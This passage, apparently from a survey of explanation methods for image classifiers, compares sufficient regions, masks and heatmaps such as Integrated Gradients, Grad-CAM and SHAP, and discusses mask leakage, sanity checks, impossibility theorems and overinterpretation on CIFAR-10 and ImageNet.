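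To enforce smoothness, the software starts from a coarser mask and spreads each of its values over the surrounding pixels, with less effect further away. Each pixel then takes the largest contribution it receives, or a close approximation to it, so a spot with a value of 1 keeps that value at its centre and fades gradually around it. Ordinary blurring would average the contributions, making a small bright spot dim and preventing it from reaching 1. Fong and colleagues prove that, with the exact maximum, the mask can't change faster from pixel to pixel than the fading pattern does, which rules out isolated dots and jagged edges.

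In one photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole photograph. Blurring a region of about 20% lowered the score roughly as much as blurring everything. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs, larger regions scored at least as high as smaller ones, even though each region came from a separate search and did not have to contain the smaller ones.

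Fong and colleagues write that any smaller mask must give a lower score. Among smooth masks, this is true by definition if the search finds the best mask of each size. In practice, the software tried only six areas, from 5% to 80%, and improved each mask step by step with no guarantee of finding the best one. A smaller region with a rougher outline could also score as well. If a network recognised a spider by its thin legs, for example, a smooth mask would have to include some of the background around them.

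The figures can also mislead readers because they show the hidden parts in black for clarity, whereas the network received blurred versions. Anyone who puts the displayed region on a black background is testing a different image. The method also needs access to the network's internals.

### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, start from any existing heatmap and decide where to cut it off. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases so that it will hold for a chosen share of new ones. It works in four steps:

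1. For each picture in a calibration set, the software computes a heatmap.
2. It finds the highest cut-off at which the remaining pixels still get the original label, with all the others set to a fixed fill.
3. It chooses one common threshold that is no higher than the individual cut-off in about 95% of the calibration pictures.
4. For a new picture, it shows every pixel that scores at or above this threshold.

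The resulting sets of pixels were often highly fragmented, so Alkhatib and Lowry added a version that keeps a whole SLIC superpixel if enough of its pixels pass the threshold. The coherent outlines in this version come from SLIC. Their code divides each picture into about 50 superpixels and requires 100 passing pixels by default. In a 224 by 224 picture, a superpixel would have about 1,000 pixels, so 90% of a visible patch could be pixels that failed the threshold.

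The stated guarantee is that the probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the label is at most 5%, if the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures. This doesn't guarantee that the region preserves the label, because calibration only ensures that the common threshold is rarely too high. When the threshold is lower than a picture's own cut-off, the region includes extra pixels, which can change the label if the network isn't monotonic.

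The table shows the measured gap at a confidence level of 95%. It uses heatmaps from FastSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP that generally gave the smallest regions.

| Pictures | Area shown, pixels | Label kept, pixels | Area shown, superpixels | Label kept, superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal | 30% | 86.9% | 24% | 93.0% |
| Playing cards | 91% | 93.6% | 66% | 97.0% |
| Dogs and cats | 19% | 88.7% | 36% | 94.9% |
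| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 37% | 84.8% | 37% | 96.0% |
| Flowers | 99.6% | 98.1% | 95% | 92.7% |
| Pets | 82% | 87.6% | 57% | 90.5% |

The pixel version met the target of keeping the label in at least 95% of cases only for flowers, where it showed almost the entire picture. The superpixel version came closer to the target but missed it on four of the six collections, though only narrowly for dogs and cats. With other heatmaps, the pixel version's rate fell as low as 79%. With KernelSHAP, another approximation of SHAP, the superpixel version showed an average of at least 94% of the picture on every collection. Showing that much usually preserves the label, so the rate can be high even when the region shown explains almost nothing.

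The threshold applies to the collection as a whole, and the software doesn't check whether each image's region keeps the label. Alkhatib and Lowry also tested only a fixed-fill background.

### When the outline gives away the label

Both the visible pixels in a reduced image and the shape they form provide information. Someone who sees a guitar-shaped hole in a grey sheet can guess the label even if only brown wood shows through it. A classifier can use the shape in the same way.

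Rong and colleagues found this problem in a common test of heatmaps. The test hides the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the altered pictures and checks how much its accuracy falls. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so the test hides the object. But the new classifier can infer the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good heatmap gets a poor score.

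They describe the effect in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the label, M the mask and x′ the altered picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered picture gives about the label, which determines the test result. The first term on the right is what the picture adds once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask gives by itself. The last term is what the mask would still add once the picture is known. If the fill is a flat colour that doesn't otherwise occur, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the last term is zero and all the information the mask gives about the label counts towards the result.

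To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without the photographs' colours or textures. On CIFAR-10, it classified almost 80% of images correctly with the most revealing type of heatmap, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs and about 10% for guessing.

To hide the shape, they replace each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, the software solves for all their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the averaging. A small network trained to spot hidden pixels made almost no errors with a flat fill and many more with this one.

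The new fill made the test much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by hiding the most important pixels first and once by hiding the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a flat fill and 0.61 with the new one. The rankings also changed little when they skipped training a new classifier, which cut the time per method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They call this faster test ROAD, for "remove and debias". *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to three ImageNet classifiers because standard tests can leak information through the pattern of removed pixels.

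The network that reached 80% was trained on thousands of masks, so its result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier can identify labels from outlines this well. But masks can affect a fixed classifier too, which is how the flatworm photograph became a "crossword puzzle" under black squares. People are also familiar with silhouettes, so an experiment on whether they recognise objects in reduced images would need a comparison group that sees only the outlines, filled with a single colour.

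The problem can be worse when one network chooses the pixels and another learns to predict the label from them. In theory, the first could keep only the pixel in position three for every picture of class three, and the second could predict the label from that position alone. *Hide&Seek* (2026) credits Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues with proving in 2021 that such codes are possible. It adds that two well-known systems of this type, L2X and INVASE, can still leak information when the output depends only on the range a feature falls into, such as positive or negative.

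Leakage can also come from explaining one label at a time. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that methods such as LIME and SHAP can make the chosen label look more likely than it is. For example, LIME's picture for "electric guitar" leaves out the parts that favoured "Labrador", although "Labrador" also had a substantial score. Jethani and colleagues prefer explanations that keep every label's score close to its score for the full input.

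### Finding the cause of a jagged border

A jagged border may come from the segmenter, the search or the classifier, and often from more than one. Changing one part of the process while keeping the rest the same can separate these causes.

| Change | Keep the same | What it means if the border moves |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation algorithm or its settings | Classifier, search method, fill | The segmenter shaped the border |
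| Random seed or order of the search | Classifier, segmentation, fill | The search shaped the border |
| The classifier's learned weights | Segmentation, search method, fill | The classifier affected which parts appear |

A border that stays the same when the seed changes isn't necessarily meaningful. Telnoff and colleagues divided scanned documents into a four-by-four grid, regardless of their content. LIME's ranking of the squares was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.975 between runs, higher than for boxes drawn around the text. When they combined text boxes with a 30 by 10 grid, the correlation fell to 0.615. As in their other comparisons, stability depended mainly on the number of regions, and the straight edges of the squares gave no information about the document or the classifier.

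When Fong and colleagues replaced VGG16's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, their masks changed markedly, so smooth masks can still depend on what the network has learned. In a milder test, Gong and colleagues trained networks for the same task on separate halves of a dataset and found that their pixel-level heatmaps had little in common. Averaging the scores within superpixels made the maps much more similar, but part of this gain is automatic, because both maps then share the same borders. Differences between the networks' heatmaps matter less to someone debugging one network than to someone who wants to learn about the objects in the photographs.

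Changing the weights can show that the classifier influenced which patches appear, but not that it responded to their jagged edges. To test the edges, one can smooth the outline while keeping the region's area the same, then compare the scores before and after with several fills. If the scores barely change, the jaggedness didn't matter to the classifier. If they drop, restoring the original edge one stretch at a time would show which part the classifier had used. The fills should include one that blends in, such as ROAD's, because on a flat background the classifier may be responding to the outline itself.

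## What a heatmap claims and what a reduced image claims

Heatmaps avoid rough outlines because they score the whole photograph instead of cutting out a piece. But a high score on the beagle's ear means different things in different methods. Calling a reduced image sufficient is a single claim, which we can confirm or refute by running the classifier once.

### What the scores measure

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among the parts of the input. It concludes that every such method depends on assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the heatmap. The table compares five common kinds of heatmap with a reduced image.

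| Picture | What it claims about a pixel or region | What the claim depends on besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | How fast the score changes when the pixel changes very slightly | Nothing |
| Integrated Gradients | The pixel's share of the change in score between a baseline picture and the photograph | The baseline and the path from it |
| Grad-CAM | How active the late-layer patterns that favour the label are at this position | The layer |
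| RISE | The average score of masked copies in which the pixel is visible | The fill and the choice of masks |
| Shapley values | The average change in score when the patch joins a random selection of other patches | The fill |
| Reduced image | The classifier gives the label when only this region is visible | The fill |

A gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes. If the score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for a very important pixel. This problem is called saturation.

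Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by starting from a baseline b, often a black picture, and fading in the photograph x. The score for pixel i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average gradient for pixel i along the way

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the total change in the classifier's score, a property called completeness that is unrelated to complete regions. As Sarpong and Commey explain, a different path from b to x would give the same total but could divide it differently among the pixels. Under the formula, a pixel identical to the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a beagle's black nose scores zero however much the classifier relies on it.

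Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from a late layer of a convolutional network. That layer contains many feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the label's score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. For ResNet-50 the grid is usually seven by seven, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The heatmap's values don't add up to the score. Averaging the gradients can also make the heatmap misrepresent the prediction, so a variant called HiResCAM skips that step.

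In RISE, an irrelevant pixel gets about the average score of all the masked copies rather than zero, so only differences between pixels are informative.

A patch's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that patch is added to the image, with the patches added one at a time in random order. Patches that haven't been added yet must be replaced with a fixed fill, content from other pictures, or content that is plausible given the visible patches. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two choices agree only when the features are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels are not.

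Some of these numbers are as testable as a reduced image. One can check a gradient by changing a pixel slightly, or check Integrated Gradients by comparing the sum of its scores with the change in the classifier's output. But software usually rescales a heatmap to fit a colour range, which removes the units. The viewer can then see that the ear scored higher than the collar, but not how much the classifier's output would fall without the ear.

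### Two patches and two classifiers

Suppose a photograph has two patches, A and B. One classifier gives the label a score of 1 if either patch is visible, and another gives it a score of 1 only if both patches are visible. Both classifiers give a score of 0 when neither patch is visible.

A patch's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over the two orders in which the patches can be added. If either patch is enough, the first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each patch comes first in one of the two orders, so its value is 1/2 in both cases.

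Least-squares slopes, as in LIME with equal weights for all copies, can't separate the two classifiers either, as in the earlier example with three superpixels. Each slope is 0.5 for both classifiers, calculated as 1 − 0.5 if either patch is enough and 0.5 − 0 if both are needed.

Gradients require scores that vary smoothly. Let a and b be the visibility of the two patches, from 0 (fully hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and let the scores be a + b − ab for the either-patch classifier and ab for the both-patches classifier. These formulas match the original scores when each patch is fully visible or fully hidden.

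| Measure for A and B | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Least-squares slopes | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, from nothing visible | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| RISE | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient at the full photograph | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Drop in score when one patch is hidden | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
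| Minimal sufficient regions | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |

The three methods that divide the total give identical heatmaps for classifiers that work in opposite ways. RISE gives different numbers, but after rescaling, both patches have the same colour in both maps. Gradients and hiding one patch at a time do distinguish the classifiers, but they give a blank map for the either-patch classifier, which could suggest that it uses neither patch.

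The sufficient regions distinguish the two classifiers. The reduced image contains both A and B for the both-patches classifier, but only one of them for the either-patch classifier. In the second case, a viewer who sees A still won't know that B alone would also be sufficient.

### What a cut-out leaves out

Two classifiers can also have the same reduced image but different heatmaps. Suppose each adds up the weights of the visible patches and outputs "beagle" if the total is at least 0.6.

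| Patch | Weight in classifier P | Weight in classifier Q |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Collar | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ear | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat in the background | −0.2 | 0 |

The muzzle and collar together reach exactly 0.6 in both classifiers, and neither part is enough alone. A search could therefore return the same minimal sufficient region for both classifiers. Because the scores are simple sums, Shapley values and least-squares slopes would equal the weights, and the two classifiers' heatmaps would look quite different.

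The reduced image omits three facts about classifier P. The muzzle counts five times as much as the collar, but the image shows both in full. The ear is as valuable as the muzzle and could replace it. The cat lowers the score, and adding it back to the muzzle and collar would reduce the total to 0.4, so P would no longer assign the label.

Some heatmaps show only part of this. Grad-CAM and LIME's default display remove negative totals, and a map that takes the absolute value of each score would colour the cat as if it supported the label.

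### From a ranking to a region

One can get a sufficient region from a heatmap by revealing pixels from the highest score down until the network gives the original label again. Kelly and Chockler did this with rankings from ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM on three networks and three collections of photographs, setting the hidden pixels to zero.

| Source of the ranking | Average size of the sufficient region, in pixels | Share of the picture |
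|---|---|---|
| ReX, all three networks | 2,173 | 4% |
| LIME, all three networks | 7,037 | 14% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 2,561 | 5% |
| Grad-CAM, Swin-T (a vision transformer) | 30,465 | 61% |

Revealing pixels in the order of any ranking eventually produces a sufficient region, since the whole photograph always restores the label. A smaller region means the ranking put fewer unnecessary pixels near the top. Grad-CAM did almost as well as ReX on ResNet-50, but on Swin-T its ranking was a poor guide to which pixels were needed to restore the label. Kelly and Chockler attribute this to Grad-CAM's dependence on the network's architecture.

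With about 60 superpixels per photograph, LIME's figure of 7,037 pixels would be roughly eight superpixels, but LIME displays five by default. On that estimate, many of the reduced images that people make with LIME's default setting would show too little to keep the label on a zero background.

ReX had an advantage in this comparison because it builds its ranking by testing whether masked pictures keep the label, which is also how Kelly and Chockler judged the regions. The gap almost disappeared when they required the region to be sufficient and necessary and to have the same score as the full photograph. ReX then needed about 53% of the picture, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%.

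### SEAMS: training a mask to preserve the output

A mask can also be trained to be sufficient from the start, rather than cut from a finished heatmap. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that learns a soft mask for each photograph without changing the network. The result looks like a heatmap, but its values indicate how visible each pixel must be to preserve the network's output.

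The software learns one positive number u for each pixel and turns it into a mask value:

M = α × u / (average of u), with anything above 1 cut back to 1

The budget α limits how much of the photograph can be visible. If α is 0.1, a pixel needs ten times the average u to be fully visible. Raising one pixel's u lowers the mask values of the others, so most mask values end up close to 0 or 1.

The network then sees a composite of three pictures:

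composite = M × photograph + D × distractor + N × blurred photograph

The distractor is a copy of the same photograph, rotated, swirled, recoloured and partly covered with grey rectangles. Its share D is 1 − M or α, whichever is smaller, and the blurred copy makes up the rest. With α at 0.1, a hidden pixel is 10% distractor and 90% blur. The distractor discourages masks that depend on leftover colours and textures, while the blur preserves the rough layout of the scene.

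Training minimises

average of (output for the composite − output for the photograph)² + 2α

The average is over small random changes to the composite, such as cropping, rotation and colour shifts. The second term rewards a small budget. The "output" can be a label's probability or one of the network's internal representations. In one example, a network scored a sundae 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". Preserving the "ice cream" probability selected the white scoop, and preserving the "chocolate sauce" probability selected the brown drizzle.

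Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine heatmap methods by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest with ROAD's blend of neighbouring colours. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, gave the label an average probability of 74.2% with SEAMS and 56.4% with the best heatmap method, DAVE. On a second transformer, the figures were 76.3% and 58.9%. With 20% of the pixels, SEAMS's lead over the best heatmap method shrank to about five percentage points or less.

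SEAMS did less well when the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels first, which tests whether those pixels are necessary. On ViT-B/16, removing the pixels that three other methods ranked highest lowered the label's probability more. One would expect this from a method that looks for a sufficient region, because other evidence for the label may remain. In photographs with several copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS typically selects one or a few, while DAVE highlights them all.

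A control experiment makes the 10% results look less impressive. Trędowicz and colleagues took 100 photographs and two smaller networks, and also tried keeping random pixels scattered across each picture. They tested each SEAMS mask on both networks, including the one it wasn't made for.

| Pixels kept (10% of the picture) | Label's probability, ViT-S/16 | Label's probability, ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
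| SEAMS mask made for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| SEAMS mask made for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| One box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

Random pixels do well because ROAD's fill can reconstruct much of a photograph from evenly spread samples. The test therefore favours scattered pixels over solid patches, whatever the network relies on. SEAMS still beat the random pixels on both networks, but by only about seven points on ViT-S/16.

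Masks for a label's probability were fairly repeatable, with an average overlap of about 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across random seeds. The overlap between masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, was only 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that different architectures rely on different visual evidence, but the table supports a weaker conclusion, because each network could also use most of what the other's mask contained. Photographs often have several sufficient regions, and the training may settle on a different one for each network.

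The results also depend on what fills the hidden area. On ten photographs, the masks preserved an average probability of 0.934 with blur, but only 0.682 with plain grey. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34. Trędowicz and colleagues treat the grey result as a conservative lower bound and acknowledge that the gap shows how much the masks rely on the blurred surroundings. A viewer who sees a SEAMS region on grey is therefore seeing a picture the network may not recognise.

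SEAMS requires access to the network's gradients and takes about 40 seconds per photograph with the standard 2,000 training steps. Shorter training can score higher on the 10% test. In one comparison, 50 steps scored 79.6% and 500 steps scored 73.1%. Longer training produces a smaller mask and leaves most of the pixels outside it unranked, so the test has to include some unranked pixels to reach 10%.

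### OPTIMUS-Prime: a heatmap from sufficient concepts

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for a sufficient set in the network's last layer rather than in the photograph. Their network sorts pictures of cats, dogs and birds. Before its final step, it reduces each picture to 512 numbers between 0 and 1. Hoarau and colleagues call these numbers concepts, although a concept need not be anything a person would recognise. The final step is linear, meaning that it multiplies each concept by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

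This makes it possible to prove the strongest kind of sufficiency, in which the label stays the same whatever values the other concepts take. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2a + b − c, and a photograph has a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, giving a lead of 2.1. If only a is fixed, the worst case for "cat" is b = 0 and c = 1, which still leaves a lead of 0.8. So a alone guarantees that "cat" beats "dog". Fixing b and c instead leaves a lead of at least 0.3, so they form another sufficient set.

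The software starts with all 512 concepts fixed and frees them one at a time, as long as the label still beats every rival in the worst case. When it can free no more, the remaining set is minimal. This check works because fixing another concept can never make the worst case worse, whereas revealing more of a photograph can change its label. The order in which the software frees concepts affects which set remains.

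The software then uses Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, a related method, to trace each selected concept back to the pixels, and adds up the resulting maps. The guarantee doesn't cover this heatmap, because each concept's value is an average over the whole picture and hiding the pixels outside the highlighted area would change it. To show that the highlighted pixels are sufficient, someone would still have to run the network on them alone.

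The sets are also large, averaging 354 to 434 of the 512 concepts depending on the order of removal. One reason may be that the worst case includes combinations of values that no photograph would produce. The method also requires an upper limit on each concept, which many modern networks lack. Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sample pictures, but this gives only a statistical guarantee.

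### Sanity checks

A heatmap can look convincing even if it depends little on the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the top. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise its training images. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain what the original network learned.

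Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps with random weights, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

After several layers were randomised, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative scores bore almost no relation to the original. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless, and a viewer could easily miss the change.

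*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the pictures and the task. In its tests, each picture contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other. The original concern remains, however, because a user with ordinary photographs may well be in the situation where Guided Backpropagation failed.

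This criticism doesn't apply to reduced images that have been tested for sufficiency. A region that keeps the label in the trained network has to pass the test again after the weights change, and it usually won't. Trędowicz and colleagues ran this check on 100 photographs, and the masks for the trained and random networks had an average overlap of only 0.04. A high-precision anchor would also have to pass its test again, but a reduced image that just shows LIME's top-ranked superpixels is never required to keep the label. The segmentation determines the borders of its patches, so they stay neat whatever the network's weights are, and the image can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing.

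Kelly and Chockler discuss a related test that adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it out. The network behaves exactly as before, but some heatmap methods give a different map. Sufficient regions stay the same, as long as the fill shifts by the same constant.

Another complaint is that heatmaps give weight to features that have no statistical connection with the label. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all do this with what statisticians call suppressor variables. For example, a classifier might subtract the brightness of the background from that of the object to correct for glare. The background is unrelated to the label, but the classifier uses it, so a heatmap that highlights it describes the classifier correctly, though not the data. Whether a reduced image includes the background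 can depend on what fills the removed regions. With a dark fill, the object alone would probably keep the label, but with a bright fill it might not.

### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some heatmap methods can't reliably show whether a model's score rises or falls when a given feature increases a little. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

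Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the input being explained. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.8. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at that input or peaked earlier and is now falling, because it depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, as long as they are flexible enough, which ordinary neural networks are. For any rule that uses only these scores to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour,

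worst-case success on one kind + worst-case success on the other ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. This limit applies to the worst case, and rules might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. On simple tables of data, gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME could outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, all five methods were close to guessing.

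The image result has limited bearing on how people read heatmaps. The features were single pixels, and slightly changing one pixel rarely changes a photograph's label, but people usually look at whole areas, such as an ear. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM or plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients give the correct answer when the change is small enough.

Correlated features cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. If patches A and B are interchangeable, one training run may rely mostly on A and another on B. An average over many models is stable but ranks the patches as tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very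 simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scoring whole groups can succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. Testing a reduced image is such a query, so the theorem doesn't undermine the answer. But the answer doesn't show what happens if the ear gets darker, and classifiers P and Q, which had the same reduced image, would respond very differently to a change in the ear. Retraining can also change which of two interchangeable patches the search returns. Listing both {A} and {B} as sufficient regions would describe the overlap better than a ranking, but would make the explanation longer.

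### Which question the picture answers

A heatmap for "husky" might explain why the classifier labeled the image "husky", why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", or why it classified the image as a dog. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions by whether they concern one answer or the contrast between two, and by whether each answer is a single class or a group of classes.

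| | Class | Group |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Why a sports car? | Why a car? |
| Contrast | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Why a car and not a truck? |

A user can also ask a mixed question, such as why the classifier saw a sports car and not some other car. Elisha and colleagues argue that most heatmaps and most tests address only the single-class question. A user who wants a contrast may misread the map. For example, fur might help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the classifier saw a dog and not a cat.

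Elisha and colleagues propose four new scores, for the two group questions, the contrast between two classes, and the mixed question. To compute each score, they black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps and track the relevant probabilities. For example, for "car and not truck", the car labels should lose probability and the truck labels should gain it. Among ten methods tested across four networks, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, scored highest, and Integrated Gradients did poorly. Scores were higher for the group questions than for the class contrasts, and the researchers infer that groups are easier to explain. This inference is shaky because the four scores have different formulas. The scores also use a single masking colour by default, although the researchers report similar trends with other fills.

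Reduced images have the same ambiguity. If the test requires "husky" to be the top label, the region is enough to keep "husky" above every other label, but the picture doesn't show which pixels separated the husky from its closest rival. A test that accepted any breed of dog would instead find a region that is enough for the classifier to choose some breed of dog. Every region that keeps "husky" on top would also pass this looser test, so the smallest region for "dog" can't be larger than the smallest one for "husky", and it may omit the markings that distinguish the breed. The caption of a reduced image should therefore state which output the test required, as well as the fill.

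## Sufficient regions that people cannot read

A classifier can keep its label for an image when given only a region in which people recognise nothing. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that this was common in the image networks of the time. They call it overinterpretation when a network confidently classifies a region that people find meaningless. They illustrate the danger with a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer.

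Test accuracy can reveal overfitting but not overinterpretation, because the patterns a network overinterprets can be as common in test photographs as in training ones. Overinterpretation also differs from an adversarial example, in which someone alters a photograph to fool the network. In overinterpretation, every visible pixel keeps its original colour.

### Five per cent of a small photograph

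The photographs in CIFAR-10 measure 32 by 32 pixels. Carter and colleagues used the backward search described earlier to keep 5% of the pixels in each one, about 51, and set the rest to the average colour. Three types of convolutional network labelled these reduced images about as accurately as the full photographs.

| Network | Full photographs | 5% chosen by the search | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
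| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks' average confidence was slightly higher on the sparse pictures than on the full ones. The networks needed only 2% to 3% of the photograph to reach 99% confidence.

The match in accuracy is not very surprising, because the search chose pixels to preserve each network's own answer, including its mistakes. A search that always succeeded would reproduce the original accuracy exactly. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and the table shows that the search nearly always finds one that preserves the network's answer.

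Four people then tried to label sparse versions of 100 photographs, ten from each class, which the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They saw all the 5% versions first, then the 30% versions, then the 50% versions.

| Pixels visible | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

Guessing would give 10%, and people reach about 94% on full photographs. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour accounts for the small advantage over guessing, since blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Only four people were tested, but the gap between their 19% and the networks' 92% or more is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison favours the networks, because the search picked pixels that the networks classified with high confidence. People would probably have scored higher on pixels chosen to help them.

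### Inception v3 and the edges of the picture

Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have far too many pixels for the original search, so Carter and colleagues wrote a faster version. It uses the network's gradients to estimate how hiding each pixel would affect the score, then hides the 100 least useful pixels at once. The method checks the final region by running it through the network, so the region is certain to be sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

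On average, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of an ImageNet photograph for 90% confidence. Averages by label ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the region followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it consisted of sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels in these regions clustered along the borders. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

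Follow-up experiments by Carter and colleagues weaken that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20's pixels had clustered along the bottom edge because the search always broke ties in the same order. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to break ties differently, the cluster moved towards the centre. The faster search also produced regions concentrated at the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search had not. They reply that the network assigned the same class to every one of these regions, so the border pixels are sufficient. But this doesn't show that the network relies on the border when the panda is also visible.

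### What a mostly blank picture can show

Carter and colleagues treat the regions as evidence of what the networks use. An alternative explanation is that a picture with 95% of its pixels blank is unlike anything in the training data, so its classification mainly shows how the network reacts to blank pixels.

Research on missingness bias, the distortion that hidden pixels cause, supports this alternative. Jain and colleagues, whose blacked-out flatworm was classified as a "crossword puzzle", also tested whether LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 were better than random ones. They hid the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the label changed. It changed about as often as when they hid random patches, or patches ranked highest for a different network. The blanks apparently affected the label much more than the loss of any particular patch did.

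Jain and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs with half of the patches blacked out. With the retrained network, hiding the patches identified by its own explanation changed the label fastest, as it should. Retraining gets a network used to blank patches, but it also produces a different network from the one someone wanted to explain.

Sridhar and colleagues, who found the same bias in a transformer trained on brain scans, measure it as

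bias = D_KL(label frequencies with parts hidden ‖ label frequencies on full inputs)

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With tiles hidden, their network drifted towards "healthy" even when the researchers spared the central tiles, where tumours were most likely to be. They call the bias superficial, because their output correction removes much of it, but add that nobody knows how it varies with the network's design and the variety of the data.

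This measure would miss any problem with the 51-pixel pictures, because a network that gives nearly all of them their original labels has nearly the same label frequencies as before, and its measured bias would be close to zero. The results with random pixels are more informative. On a balanced set of 2,000 photographs similar to CIFAR-10, ResNet20 scored 10.00% in every run with random pixels, which is what a network would score if it gave every picture the same label. If the network does have such a default label, the chosen pixels have to overcome it, and the size of a region depends partly on how hard that is for the label in question.

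### Training new networks on the visible pixels

Carter and colleagues responded to the objection about blanks by training new networks only on sparse versions of the training photographs, then testing them on sparse versions of the test photographs. For these networks, a mostly blank picture is normal. If the chosen pixels had worked only because of how one network happened to react to blanks, a new network should have struggled to learn from them.

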